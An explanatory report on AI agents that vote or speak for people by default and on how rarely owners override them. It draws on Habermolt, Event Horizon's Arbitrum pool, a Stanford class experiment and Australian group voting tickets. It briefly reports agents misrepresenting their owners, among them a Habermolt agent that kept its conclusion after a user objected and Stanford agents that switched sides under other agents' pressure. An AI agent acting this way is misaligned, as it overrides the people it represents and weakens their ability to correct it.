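# Default effects and human override of votes cast by AI agents

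## How an AI agent votes by default and how a person can overrule it

A personal voting agent is software that casts votes for one person. It holds a profile of that person's views, built from questionnaires, past votes, conversations or other data. A language model or other prediction program uses the profile to predict how the person would vote on a new question. In the most hands-off version, the agent casts a default vote whenever its owner gives no instruction on a question. The owner can override that vote by replacing it with a different one before the count closes. Overrides are the main safeguard against wrong predictions, but they work only if people use them.

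### Where the idea comes from

In *Augmented Democracy*, a page of questions and answers, the physicist César Hidalgo proposes giving each citizen a "digital twin", a personalised virtual representation that either informs the citizen's decisions or makes them on the citizen's behalf. He traces the idea, which he called augmented democracy, to a conversation in Santiago de Chile on January 11, 2018, with friends and a newspaper editor who were worried about the future of democracy.

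Hidalgo then presented the idea in a TED talk, which Amara transcribed as *A bold idea to replace politicians*. He starts from the problem that people have limited attention. In the 114th US Congress, the House of Representatives considered more than 6,000 bills and the Senate more than 3,000, far more than citizens voting directly could study. Existing experiments in direct democracy already struggle with far fewer decisions. Madrid let residents decide how to spend up to €30 million, but Hidalgo notes that only a few proposals drew more than a few dozen votes. In his view, a software agent could read and vote on everything.

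Hidalgo wanted only unofficial, experimental systems with non-binding results, and he thought the technology of the time could not produce a competent twin. Language models have since made one somewhat more feasible. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) trained several models on choices that Brazilian volunteers had made between pairs of policies from the two main presidential programmes of 2022. The models predicted a volunteer's remaining choices better than a rule that assumed everyone always sided with their own camp's candidate. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) goes further than Hidalgo and proposes that every citizen's agent should actually vote on legislation.

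### Where people propose or use such agents

Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) are the furthest along in using AI agents to vote. These are online bodies whose members typically hold digital tokens and vote on spending and rules, with a blockchain recording the outcome. Turnout is low. According to BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggested in February 2026 that members train personal agents on their own past actions and let those agents vote for them. BeTrueCore, which is building a rival system, accepts his diagnosis but wants people to cast the votes themselves. At least one service, Event Horizon, already runs agents that vote by default for their users. DeGov's *Agent Delegate* instead describes a single AI delegate per organisation, to which any member may assign voting power, so it has no individual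 owner whose views it is supposed to match.

Shareholder meetings have a similar turnout problem. Hunter (2026) reports in *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* that holders of about a quarter of Goldman Sachs's shares did not vote in 2025 on $80 million in retention bonuses for its two top executives. People who own shares through a mutual fund usually cannot vote, because the fund's manager votes for them. Some managers now let investors choose a voting policy from a menu, but only 2% of eligible investors did so in a pilot by the fund company Vanguard. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) cite that figure in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* and propose agents trained on each investor's stated preferences instead.

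In consultations, an agent argues for its owner's views and might not vote at all. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) tested this with 746 people. Participants preferred being represented by agents to giving their input to a single AI model, though most would rather have taken part themselves. Agents instructed to be wordier or less cooperative had more influence on the outcome.

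Hidalgo avoids the question of whether the law on public elections would accept a ballot cast by software, since his systems would not affect official policy. Lavi concedes that her model would need leaders willing to set it up and then step aside. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, treats agents that vote for citizens as speculative and suggests that uses outside government may come first. None of the three mentions a country whose law lets an agent cast a binding ballot.

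### One vote, from question to count

Take a voter who belongs to several online organisations and whose agent casts 200 votes a year for her. A single vote goes like this:

1. An organisation publishes a question with a closing date, for example whether to spend part of its reserves on a security audit.
2. The agent's software combines the voter's stored profile with the text of the proposal and any background material. A language model returns a choice (for, against or abstain) and a written reason.
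3. The system records the vote and sends the voter a notice. Fulay and colleagues recommend that it give the agent's reasoning as well as its choice.
4. The override window opens. Until it closes, the voter can put her own vote in place of the agent's. The window may be shorter than the organisation's own voting period, since the service may need time to pass the result on; Event Horizon's *Technical specifications* put the gap at 24 hours.
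5. The organisation counts the votes. If the voter did nothing, the agent's vote has the same weight as one she cast herself.

If she doesn't respond at step 4, the count is the same whether she agreed, never opened the notice, or disagreed and meant to deal with it on Sunday.

Proposals tend to conflate correcting the agent with correcting its vote. Users of Hidalgo's system could tell the twin that a prediction was wrong. Fulay and colleagues want shareholders to supply context, clear up misreadings and adjust their preferences over time. These corrections improve later votes but don't change a vote already cast unless the system also provides an override.

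### Advising, asking first, or voting unless stopped

With the least freedom, an agent only advises, and the person casts every vote. With more freedom, it prepares a vote and casts it once the person approves. With the most, it votes unless the person stops it. Hidalgo describes this range in the Amara transcript, where users may leave an avatar "on autopilot", have it ask them every time, or choose anything in between. AI Frontiers describes an agent between these extremes that votes alone when its owner's past behaviour makes the answer clear and otherwise asks.

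The arrangements differ in what happens when the voter does nothing. A voter who ignores an agent that only advises or asks for approval ordinarily casts no vote on that question, but an agent with authority to proceed votes for her anyway, possibly against her own view. Only this last arrangement produces default votes, and only an override can correct them.

Two other powers are often also called overrides. A veto cancels an agent's vote, or a decision that agents' votes have produced, and puts no other vote in its place. Either the person or a body such as an elected council may hold it. An opt-out ends the arrangement, so the agent casts no further votes. Suppose the agent votes yes on a yes-or-no question and the voter would have said no. An override moves the margin by two votes, because it removes a yes and adds a no, while a personal veto moves it by one. Opting out prevents later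 mistakes by the agent but may leave this vote in place. The documentation of Realms, a governance platform for online organisations, describes revoking the agent's delegation as "human override", but that is an opt-out. A voter with only that option would have to dismiss an agent that is usually right to object to a single vote.

### The correction chain

An agent's vote is wrong if it differs from the one the person would have cast after considering the question. A vote that differs from the person's snap reaction may therefore still be right, and a hasty override can turn a right vote into a wrong one. Fulay and colleagues hope that agents will eventually predict what investors would choose with more time and knowledge.

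Suppose the voter's agent matches her considered choice 90% of the time. Of its 200 votes a year, 180 are right and 20 are wrong. To correct one of the 20 she has to open the notice, see that the vote is wrong, and override it before the window closes. These stages form the correction chain, and the share of wrong votes that she corrects is the product of the rates at which they get through:

share corrected = P(notice opened) × P(error seen, given an opened notice) × P(override in time, given a seen error)

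With illustrative rates of 30%, 40% and 50%, the year looks like this:

| Stage | Share that passes | Wrong votes still on course for correction |
|---|---|---|
| Agent casts a wrong vote | – | 20 |
| Voter opens the notice | 30% | 6 |
| Voter sees the error | 40% | 2.4 |
| Voter overrides in time | 50% | 1.2 |

She corrects 6% of the wrong votes, or about 1.2 a year, leaving 18.8 uncorrected. Her corrections raise the agent's match rate from 90% to 90.6%. The three rates are illustrative, and later sections give measured ones.

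No single rate is absurdly low, but multiplied together they leave very few corrections, and perfecting any one of them would still leave most of the 20 errors uncorrected. If the voter opened every notice and the other rates stayed the same, she would correct 4. If she instead spotted every error in the notices she opened, she would correct 3. If she instead followed through on every error she spotted, she would correct 2.4.

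Checking the notices also takes a lot of work for few corrections. If she opens notices without regard to whether the agent was right, she opens 60 a year, and 54 of them report votes she agrees with. She opens 50 notices for every vote corrected.

The stages are kept separate because different habits of mind act at different stages. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own information or judgement would contradict it, lowers the second rate. The default effect, the tendency to keep an option because it applies when one does nothing, can stop someone who has already seen the error from overruling the vote. Each rate applies only to votes that passed the previous stage, and people who open notices may know more about the subject than people who don't, so multiplying rates from unrelated groups gives at best a rough estimate.

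The 90% is also an assumption, and it may be too high. In *Generative AI Voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) gave language models the traits and preferences of real voters and compared the models' choices with the voters' own. In two-option US national elections, the choices matched 82.3% of the time on average. At that rate, the voter's agent would cast about 35 wrong votes a year, and the same chain would correct about two. On a Swiss city's participatory budgeting ballot, where residents choose among many projects, individual agreement was only 5.2%. The models were GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B, all several generations old, so current agents may well do better. Still, a match rate for yes-or-no questions is weak evidence of how closely agents would match voters on ballots with dozens of options.

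### Control or formality

Lavi argues that the owner stays in charge because the owner controls the agent's operation throughout, and decides how much freedom it has and when to step in on a particular matter. Rare use of the override is consistent with this view. Most votes need no correction, and a voter who caught every error in the example would still override only 10% of the time. The override rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many votes were wrong. People can also focus on the questions they care about, so the one or two votes they correct may be the ones that mattered most to them.

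Defenders can add that if the agent didn't vote by default, often no vote would be cast. If the agent had to wait for approval and the voter answered 30% of its requests, she would cast 60 votes a year and miss 140, of which the agent would have gotten 126 right. Fulay and colleagues argue similarly that small shareholders participate so little today that even an imperfect agent could give them more influence.

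Sceptics start from Hidalgo's own premise that people lack the attention to vote on 200 questions, and doubt that they would have the attention to check 200 votes. If few people use the override, most of the power stays with whoever designed the default. Lechterman (2025) objects to Hidalgo's scheme on similar grounds in *Could AI replace politicians?*, arguing that the experts who write the algorithms would become the real kingmakers. Fulay and colleagues themselves list passive delegation among the risks.

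Another, slower risk is that people who stop debating and deciding may lose the ability to do so, and may come to believe the AI's version of their preferences, as AI Frontiers warns. Such a voter could open every notice and find nothing to object to. She would feel well represented, but the second rate in the chain would fall.

Much of this disagreement is about quantities. If the three rates were equal, each would have to be about 79% for the voter in the example to correct even half of her agent's wrong votes.

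## What happened where AI agents already voted or spoke for people

On Habermolt, a public website where AI agents join group discussions for their users, 8 of 91 users revised an opinion their agent had submitted. This is the most direct published measure of how often people correct an agent that has already spoken for them. Event Horizon's agents cast votes that counted in a real organisation, but the operator doesn't appear to have published how many of those votes the agents' owners overrode. In a 2026 Stanford class, agents voted on behalf of students, who could see their agents make mistakes but couldn't stop them.

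### How Habermolt's agents take part

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a site where AI agents join discussions on behalf of their users. An agent interviews each new user by chat and writes what it learns into a free-text document called its memory. The user also sets a schedule for the agent's runs. At each run, the agent goes through the open discussions and joins those for which it rates its memory as sufficient. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences in the user's name and ranks the statements competing to become the group's consensus. It may also add a statement of its own. The site then combines all the agents' rankings to pick the winning statement.

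The user takes no part in this and may not know that the discussion exists. Her agent's ranking is close to a default vote, and the opinion is a short speech that goes with it. She can instead send the agent to a particular discussion, and it will interview her on the topic first.

Afterwards she can edit the memory, the opinion, the ranking or the agent's proposed statement. She can also withdraw the opinion or ask the agent to rewrite it. The site recalculates the result at once. Discussions stay open unless their creator closes them, so it should be easier for her to act in time, the last stage of the correction chain, than in a vote that closes within days.

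Because users are absent when their agents act, the site sends each of them a weekly email. A language model compares every action the user hasn't reviewed with the agent's memory and scores the risk that the action misrepresents her. The email starts with the riskiest action and links to the page where she can change it. Reading it takes far less attention than reading a notice for every action. But if the memory is wrong, the check can miss an opinion that misrepresents the user, because the opinion matches the memory.

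### How few users revised anything

Of the 91 users whose agents ran on Habermolt's own servers and had submitted at least one opinion, 8 (9%) ever revised one. Among the opinions themselves, 82% never changed. The other 18% could include many revisions by a few active users, as well as updates that agents made themselves during scheduled runs. Low and colleagues found exactly one ranking per agent in each discussion, so apparently nobody replaced their agent's ranking, which is the part that most resembles a vote.

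In 12 recorded exchanges, users told the agent what was wrong and asked for a rewrite, and in 9 they saved the result. Several softened a claim, for example by calling AI "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure. Others added a position that the agent had left out, and one user asked for simpler language because the opinion made no sense to them. One of the users who gave up had objected to an argument for world government. In its rewrite, the agent conceded the user's historical point but kept the conclusion. About half of these exchanges followed a one-off email that pointed users to risky actions, so they don't show how often people would complain unprompted.

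Many of these faults are too subtle to appear in a yes-or-no vote, so people could override an agent's votes less often than they revise the opinions it states for them. But a vote for the wrong side is easier to spot than an overly strong adjective.

The agents might also have been right most of the time, leaving few users with anything to correct. Low and colleagues did not ask users what they would have written themselves, so it is unknown how many opinions were wrong or what share of those users corrected. Only 8 of 91 users revised an opinion, but some evidence suggests the agents were less faithful than that figure implies. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike (0.745 on a similarity score with a maximum of 1) than opinions written after an interview on the topic (0.649), although only 33 opinions followed an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from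 memory opened with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". Users may have agreed with those opinions, but the wording probably came more from the language model than from the users.

With only 91 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 16%, even if they were a random sample of some larger population. They were also volunteers on an experimental site, so they were probably more curious than most people about what an agent does. But the discussions weren't binding, and Low and Duys (2026) write in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that people don't bother to check an agent when the outcome won't change anything. Low and Duys had designed revision as an afterthought, and came to think that getting people to return is at least as hard as representing them faithfully. Binding votes might bring more people back, but Habermolt can't show whether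 they would.

### Why a correction doesn't reach earlier contributions

A Habermolt agent uses its memory only when it writes an opinion, so correcting the memory later doesn't change opinions it has already written. The site doesn't record which opinions drew on which passages in the memory, so the user has to find and revise each affected opinion herself. Low and colleagues point out that this problem gets worse the more active the agent has been.

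Suppose the profile of the voter with 200 votes a year records that she opposes all marketing budgets, when she only dislikes paid advertising. Her agent votes against six marketing budgets before she notices. Correcting the profile changes only how the agent votes from then on. On Habermolt she could also correct the six earlier votes, but in an organisation where those votes have closed, they are final. The number of wrong votes that stand therefore depends on how soon she notices the error.

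Low and colleagues suggest dividing the memory into separate items that users can trace to particular contributions. They also want users to mark whether the agent got something wrong or they have changed their minds, since Habermolt can't currently distinguish the two. An agent's mistake is a reason to check old votes for similar mistakes, while a change of mind may not be.

### Event Horizon's move from people to agents

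Event Horizon worked in the Arbitrum DAO, which governs Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum. Members have voting power in proportion to the ARB tokens they hold, and they can assign it to a delegate. According to Dune's *Arbitrum DAO* (2025), delegates together had voting power of about 320 million ARB in March 2025.

A member with a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens has almost no influence in such a system. In *Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool* (2024), Event Horizon asked the DAO to lend the voting power of 7 million ARB from its treasury for one year. Anyone who passed an identity check could get a free pass to join the pool. The pool cast all of its voting power for whichever position most participants took, so each participant had more influence when fewer took part.

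Event Horizon had expected a few thousand voters per proposal, but it reported an average of 10 to 15 over the first six months. After dozens of calls with users, it concluded that they cared about the DAO but didn't have time to follow it. It then switched to AI agents that users could set up in under two minutes by answering a few questions. Within two weeks, the pool grew from about 10 voters to 150.

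The later number counts agents. In the forum debate on the pool's future, SEEDGov, another delegate in the DAO, noted that 187 agents were active when barely 18 people had voted the previous December, and asked who controlled the agents. The question was reasonable because the pool had recently suffered a Sybil attack, in which one person poses as many. Event Horizon responded by tracking internet addresses, blocking services that disguise them, and reserving the power to freeze suspicious agents. Even if every agent had a separate owner, the rise shows only that people were willing to set agents up, and they may never have looked at a vote afterwards.

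### What an owner could override

Owners could preview how their agent would vote, and afterwards read its reasons in a history tab. To override a vote, an owner told the agent in chat how to vote on that proposal. Owners could once choose an option on the proposal page themselves, but Event Horizon, the company that ran the agents, removed that method to make fake accounts easier to catch, since it could read every chat and block an agent. Every override then had to go through both the agent and the company.

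An override also changed less than it would in an ordinary vote. On one grants proposal, the pool's participants split 79 to 17 in favour. At least 32 of the 79 would have had to switch sides to change how the pool's 7 million ARB were cast.

The closest thing to a published override count is Event Horizon's remark that a handful of the 17 votes against in that same vote were "forced votes", cast on outside instruction. The instructions presumably came from owners, but some of those agents might have voted no anyway, so not every forced vote was necessarily an override. The remark also doesn't cover any forced votes in favour. It shows that somebody used the chat to direct a vote, but it isn't enough to calculate an override rate.

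### The committee's veto and the offer to abstain

The 2024 proposal let any three members of a five-person committee veto the pool's vote by turning it into an abstention. According to r3gen's *Arbitrum Token Flow Report* (2024), the DAO then gave the committee's role to its Multisig Support Service (MSS), a paid group that looked after multisig wallets, which need several people's signatures to move funds. Event Horizon later promised to keep the veto window open for 22 hours after the pool's internal vote closed, and to alert the MSS to suspicious results, such as a late surge of votes or a close margin.

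A few paid people alerted to a specific oddity are more likely to check it than an owner with one free agent among many. But the paid people were looking for manipulation of the pool, and a committee can't tell from a vote count that one agent has misread its owner.

When delegates worried about the pool's size, Event Horizon offered to abstain whenever a vote was contentious and the pool was likely to decide it. It argued that this and the veto left the DAO with effectively no risk. The offer would have protected other members from a serious mistake by the pool, but it would also have cancelled the votes of owners who had checked and corrected their agents. Owners would have had little reason to do this work, since their corrections would have counted only when they didn't affect the result.

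Abstaining isn't always neutral either. In a November 2025 vote listed by Goverland (2025), abstentions and votes in favour both counted towards the minimum turnout of 3% of votable tokens. Under such a rule, a forced abstention could help pass a proposal that most of the pool opposed.

### How the delegation ended

In May 2025 L2BEAT, a research group and delegate, asked the DAO to reconsider the loan. L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* (2025) argued that the DAO had lent its tokens to bring more people into governance and had never approved a switch to agents. Members could leave the loan at 7 million ARB, cut it to 100,000 or end it. The poll was due to run from May 29 to June 5 on Snapshot, a site for votes held off the blockchain.

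The option to cut the loan to 100,000 ARB won, and the MSS began returning the other 6.9 million, according to an update in the proposal's forum thread. Event Horizon had backed the proposal, and its own pool cast 189 votes for the cut, 25 for no change and 3 for ending the loan, with 1 abstention. The cut reduced the pool's voting power from about 32,000 ARB to about 460 for each of those 218 participants. That was roughly half the $500 worth of tokens that Event Horizon had called a drop in the bucket when it asked for the loan.

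Delegates who explained their votes mostly objected to the unapproved change of purpose, the weak results and the size of the pool. Some wanted to keep the 7 million in use because the DAO was struggling to reach its minimum turnout. Delegates debated the arrangement as a whole, and the result could have been the same even if every agent had voted exactly as its owner would have.

The remaining 100,000 ARB stayed with Event Horizon for longer than planned. The 2024 terms set a one-year limit with a "non-optimistic" renewal, presumably meaning the loan would end unless the DAO voted to extend it. Shreves (2026), in *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, writes that the loan expired around September 2025 and that the DAO declined to renew it. But the Arbitrum Foundation's *MSS handover reporting* (2026) lists the tokens in the Event Horizon wallet on December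 31, 2025, and the foundation's records still show them there on March 31, 2026. The foundation recorded their return to the treasury between April and June 2026. The pool kept voting in the meantime, and participants cast 366 votes on the November 2025 proposal that Goverland lists.

The loan therefore ran at least six months past its term. The MSS could not have ended it on time because, according to Regen's *Arbitrum Token Flow Report* (2025), the DAO had wound the group down in June 2025 and passed its wallets to the Foundation. The one-year limit didn't stop the agents by itself, because somebody still had to move the tokens.

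### Whether continued use shows satisfaction

Event Horizon argued that an owner who lets an agent go on voting is presumably satisfied with how well it represents them, because the owner can correct or override it at any time. This is plausible for owners who follow their agents closely. They would probably abandon an agent that kept voting against their wishes, so a wave of departures would suggest that agents were representing owners poorly. Event Horizon doesn't appear to have published how many owners left.

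Continued use is weak evidence of satisfaction, because an owner who has forgotten about the agent also lets it go on voting. The agent costs nothing to keep and continues until someone tells it to stop. In the usage figures, an owner who reads every preview and agrees looks the same as one who never came back after the two-minute set-up. In the running example, the voter whose agent gets 20 votes a year wrong, and who corrects about one of them, would also count as satisfied.

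By the same reasoning, 83 of Habermolt's 91 users were content with every opinion their agents gave. Low and colleagues instead treat the lack of revisions as a sign that the safeguard isn't working. We can't tell which reading is right from the lack of revisions alone. Event Horizon suggested a better test, asking owners after a vote whether the agent had chosen as they would have. No results from such follow-ups seem to be public.

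Event Horizon also argued that 1,000 agents with 95% accuracy would represent people better than 10 humans who vote for themselves. The 95% figure is hypothetical, and the comparison works best if agents make different mistakes, because errors in opposite directions then largely cancel out. But agents built on the same model may lean the same way, as the near-identical openings on Habermolt suggest. In a pool that votes as a block, a shared error could decide all of the pool's votes.

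### Errors that students could see but not explain

Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes two experiments that the instructors of a Stanford class ran with their thirty undergraduates. The students first answered yes or no to ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their answers would later serve as a test. Each student then spent a class session teaching an agent about their views. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer models have since surpassed.

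The agents matched the students' earlier answers 62% of the time on average, compared with about 50% expected from coin flips. Two students' agents matched all ten answers. One of these students had asked for rapid-fire questions on the topics the agent knew least about, and the other had told the agent to challenge his answers. Such a small test can't show that these methods caused the perfect scores. The students' first answers may also have been hasty, so some mismatches may not have been wrong votes as defined here. If every mismatch were a wrong vote, a 62% match rate would give the voter in the running example 76 wrong votes a year instead of 20.

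In the second experiment, the instructors put the agents into a simulated legislature. Each agent had 100 tokens, which it could offer to other agents for their votes on three proposals that had divided the class. Students could follow the debate on one screen and their own agent's reasoning on another, but they couldn't change or cancel a vote.

One student watched her agent vote against every one of her preferences and couldn't work out why from the log. Another saw her agent switch sides on the proposal she cared about most. She guessed that she hadn't given it enough of her personality to withstand pressure from other agents, but she had no way to check. The simulation's rules may have made some votes harder to trace. Once an agent accepted a deal, the program enforced the promised vote whatever the agent wrote later, so the recorded vote could contradict the agent's latest reasoning.

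These students were unusually well placed to notice errors, because they were all in the room watching and had only three votes to follow, on proposals they had already answered themselves. They couldn't intervene, so the experiment gives no override rate, but it does distinguish noticing an error from understanding it. Someone who knows that a vote is wrong can override it without knowing why the agent cast it. But without the reason, she can't tell what to change in the agent's profile, and the same fault may produce another wrong vote that she has to catch. On a proposal she has no view about yet, the agent's reasons may be the only thing she can check.

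## How often people overrule default votes in elections and shareholder meetings

Several voting systems fill in people's votes without any AI. The longest record comes from Australia, where voters could adopt a party's ranking of every candidate by writing a single "1". In elections to the Senate, the upper house of the federal parliament, between 3% and 15% of voters wrote their own ranking instead. In the state of Victoria, voters could overrule the party by writing only five numbers, yet fewer than one in ten did so at the last two elections under that system. Swiss voters, by contrast, change roughly half of the ballots they hand in.

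Nobody recorded how many of the filled-in votes were wrong, so these figures aren't correction rates. But they come from millions of people in binding elections, whereas Habermolt had 91 users and nothing at stake.

### How a single "1" became a full ranking

Australians elect senators by ranking candidates, and a vote can pass to the next candidate in the ranking when one wins or is eliminated. Before 1984, voters had to rank every candidate, and a numbering mistake could invalidate the ballot. In *The new Senate voting system and the 2016 election*, Muller (2018) reports that 9.9% of Senate ballots were invalid in 1983. In a sample of invalid ballots from 1977 and 1983, more than three quarters contained unintentional errors.

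Parliament responded with the group voting ticket. Each party registered a ranking of all the candidates, including its rivals'. A voter who wrote "1" in the party's box, above a thick line on the ballot, adopted that ranking in full. To overrule it, she had to number the individual candidates below the line, of whom there could be up to 110. Voters were instructed to number every candidate, but according to the election analyst Antony Green in *The Senate results*, the working requirement was 90% of the boxes, which still meant 99 numbers on the longest ballot.

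Group voting tickets reduced invalid Senate votes, as intended, to an average of 3.1% (Reid, 2023, *Group voting tickets and Victoria*). Defenders of AI agents similarly argue that a default produces a vote where there would otherwise be none.

Voters could not easily find out what they were agreeing to, though. A party could register up to three tickets, and officials split its votes evenly among them, so a voter couldn't know which ranking her ballot would follow. The tickets were public, but Muller doubts that many people studied such complex documents. The chair of the parliamentary committee that reviewed the 2013 election thought voters had no practical way to trace where their votes would go.

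Tickets could transfer a vote to a party very different from the one the voter chose. In one Victorian region in 2018, the Transport Matters Party began with 2,630 votes, or 0.62%. It gained votes through tickets as other candidates were eliminated, and a late transfer of 10,992 Labor votes moved it ahead of the Greens. It finished with 75,390 votes and won a seat. Few Labor voters could have predicted this when they wrote "1" on their ballots, though some may have been happy with the result.

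### How many voters wrote their own ranking

The share of Australian Senate voters who numbered candidates themselves fell by about three quarters in three decades. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Above the line and below the line voting* reports the share who voted above the line, and the table below gives the remainder.

| Election | Candidates nationwide | Voters who ranked candidates themselves |
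|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 202 | 14.7% |
| 1987 | 255 | 13.3% |
| 1990 | 223 | 8.6% |
| 1993 | 266 | 5.6% |
| 2001 | 285 | 4.8% |
| 2007 | 367 | 3.2% |
| 2013 | 529 | 3.5% |

The Commission found that voters used the tickets more where ballots were longer. In elections from 1984 to 2013, the correlation between the number of candidates and the share of voters using a ticket was 0.74, so candidate numbers accounted for about 55% of the variation. Each extra candidate added another number to write and another chance of a mistake, which may explain the pattern.

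Ballot length can't fully explain how often voters overruled the tickets. Between 1987 and 1990 the number of candidates fell, yet the share of voters who overruled the tickets dropped by more than a third. Voters may have got used to writing "1". Between 2007 and 2013 the number of candidates rose by 44% but the share hardly changed, perhaps because the people still numbering their own ballots were committed enough to do so on a ballot of almost any length.

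Local voting habits also affect the comparison between states and territories. Tasmania and the Australian Capital Territory (ACT) had short ballots and the highest shares of people voting below the line, but their own elections also use a system that resembles voting below the line. The Northern Territory's ballots were short too, but only 8% of its voters ranked candidates themselves in 2013, compared with 20% in the ACT.

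The tickets helped to make ballots longer. Small parties could win seats by trading places on one another's tickets, so more of them stood. Green counts an average of 7.7 groups per state ballot in 1984 and 33.7 in 2013. The default therefore gradually made itself harder to overrule. Similarly, if AI agents make voting easier, organisations may put more questions to a vote, leaving owners with more votes to check.

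### Victoria's easier override

Victoria used tickets for its own upper house from 2006, but voters could reject them by numbering as few as five candidates, which took less than a minute. In 2018, 7.05% of voters did so, while about 93% kept the ticket. At the 2013 Senate election, 2.7% of Victorians overruled the ticket, which required numbering nearly every candidate. The elections were five years apart and differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that more voters overrule a default when doing so takes less effort.

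The tickets became a scandal shortly before the 2022 election, when Glenn Druery, a consultant who arranged deals between small parties, was covertly recorded boasting about his method and describing a $55,000 fee. The Melbourne newspaper *The Age* urged worried readers to vote below the line. The share of voters who did so rose to 9.4%, a third more than in 2018, and Reid thinks the publicity plausibly contributed. About nine in ten voters still used a ticket after weeks of publicity about its flaws.

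Some voters who disliked parts of their party's ticket may still have preferred it to a short ranking of their own. The ticket ranked every candidate, while a ballot that ranked only five could run out of candidates before the count ended.

Victoria no longer used the tickets at its election on November 28, 2026. In July, the government introduced a bill to abolish them, promising in the Premier of Victoria's *Making Victoria's Elections Fairer and More Transparent* (2026) to put voters in control of their preferences. The upper house passed the reform in August. AAP's *Upper house shake-up looms as old voting system binned* describes Victoria as the last Australian jurisdiction to have kept the system. Voters at the election had to number at least five parties above the line or five candidates below it (The Queenslander, *Upper-house vote change could hand One Nation power*, 2026).

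The City of Melbourne's council elections were the one known exception to the end of group voting tickets, but the state parliament voted in September to end them there too, according to The Tally Room's *The final blow to group voting tickets* (2026). The Tally Room's *Victorian upper house ballot papers shrink to 16-year low* (2026) reports that the state ballots had shrunk by November, with 303 candidates, down from 454 in 2022. Numbering five boxes now covers at least a third of the groups on any ballot, compared with 22% on most ballots in 2022.

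### After the Senate dropped its tickets

The Senate had made the same change a decade earlier. From the July 2016 election, the ballot instructions were to rank at least six parties above the line or at least 12 candidates below it. A smaller default remained, because a vote above the line still follows each party's own order of candidates. Voters had to number about six more boxes to overrule that order than to accept it.

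The share of people voting below the line rose from 3.5% in 2013 to 6.5%, although there were more candidates. The Australian Electoral Commission attributes this mainly to the reduced effort, which is probably right. The increase might have been larger if the reform had not also removed one reason for voting below the line. People who objected only to the deals between parties could now rank the parties themselves above the line.

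In Tasmania, the share of voters who voted below the line rose from 10% to 28%. The rules were the same across the country, so lower effort can't explain why the share rose so much more in Tasmania than in the mainland states, where between 5% and 9% of voters went below the line. Muller attributes the increase to Lisa Singh, a Labor senator whose campaign asked people to vote for her below the line, against the order her party had chosen. These voters had a specific objection to the default, and the campaign told them how to act on it.

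The 2025 election had no comparable campaign. *2025 Senate Notes Part Two* (Bonham, 2025) reports that voting below the line fell in every state and territory, reaching its lowest level since the reform everywhere except the ACT. Overriding the default was as easy as before, but fewer people had, or knew of, a reason to do so.

### Did voters agree with the tickets?

A low override rate could mean that most people liked their party's ranking. The Senate reform is a rough test of this, because parties still hand out how-to-vote cards that recommend an order, but voters now have to write the numbers themselves. If voters had broadly agreed with the tickets, one might expect many to copy the cards.

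Most Australian Senate voters don't copy their party's how-to-vote card. Bonham found that in the mainland states in 2025, 16–20% of Labor's above-the-line voters copied the party's card, compared with 25–31% for the Coalition, the main conservative alliance, and 8–13% for the Greens. In 2013, when group voting tickets were still in use, more than 96% of all voters accepted a party's complete ranking.

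The two figures aren't directly comparable, because some voters never saw a card, and a voter who swapped the card's fifth and sixth choices counts as not copying it, even if the swap didn't affect the result. Voters may also have been more willing to follow a party in the past. Michael Maley, a former electoral official whom Muller quotes, recalled that the great majority were already following the cards before 1984. Voters then had to number every candidate, so a card saved far more work than it does now.

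Still, the gap is so wide that many people who accepted a ticket probably would have ranked the parties differently. Suppose 40% of voters in 2013 would, after some thought, have ranked the parties differently from a ticket. If everyone who voted below the line was among them, voters corrected about 9% of the wrong rankings (3.5 out of 40). The 40% is only an assumption, but if at least 18% of the rankings were wrong, voters corrected less than a fifth of them.

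Recommendations can also influence people who don't follow them exactly. In 2025 the Coalition recommended the right-wing party One Nation in every state for the first time. In Victoria, the share of Coalition voters' preferences that went to One Nation rather than to Labor or to neither rose from 21% to 62%, according to Green. That rise is larger than the share of Coalition voters who copied the Coalition's how-to-vote card, so some voters who didn't copy it must also have changed their preferences. Some may have heard about the recommendation in the news, and others may have come to prefer One Nation for their own reasons. An AI agent that only advises could therefore still considerably influence its owner's vote.

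Australians will number more than one party when instructed to. In 2016, the instructions called for at least six parties above the line, and 87% of above-the-line voters numbered exactly six. Only 6% numbered more, and only 3% stopped after one. Most people seem to have followed the instructions and done no more, as they had under the tickets.

Voting is compulsory in Australia, so these rates include many people with little interest in politics. People who choose to set up an AI agent may care more about how it votes. But every Australian voter had the ballot in front of them and had to write something on it, while an agent's owner first has to notice that there is a vote.

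### ExxonMobil's standing instruction

The oil company ExxonMobil's retail voting programme lets individual investors give one standing instruction to vote their shares as the board of directors recommends at every meeting. Davis Polk's *New ExxonMobil program for retail shareholders aims to promote greater participation* (2025) presents the programme as a remedy for low turnout. Individuals held nearly 40% of ExxonMobil's shares at its most recent annual meeting but voted only a quarter of them, which left about 30% of all the company's shares unvoted. Davis Polk is the law firm that helped to design the programme, so its account is favourable.

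The arrangement resembles voting through an AI agent in several ways. Joining is voluntary and free. Participants can override the instruction at any meeting by voting in the usual way, and they can opt out at any time. The company reminds them once a year that the instruction is in force.

US rules would normally prevent an instruction from lasting this long. A proxy, which authorises someone else to vote on a shareholder's behalf, can usually cover only the next annual meeting. In September 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, told ExxonMobil in a no-action letter that they wouldn't recommend enforcement if it ran the programme as described. The letter relaxed the one-meeting limit for this programme but didn't change the rule.

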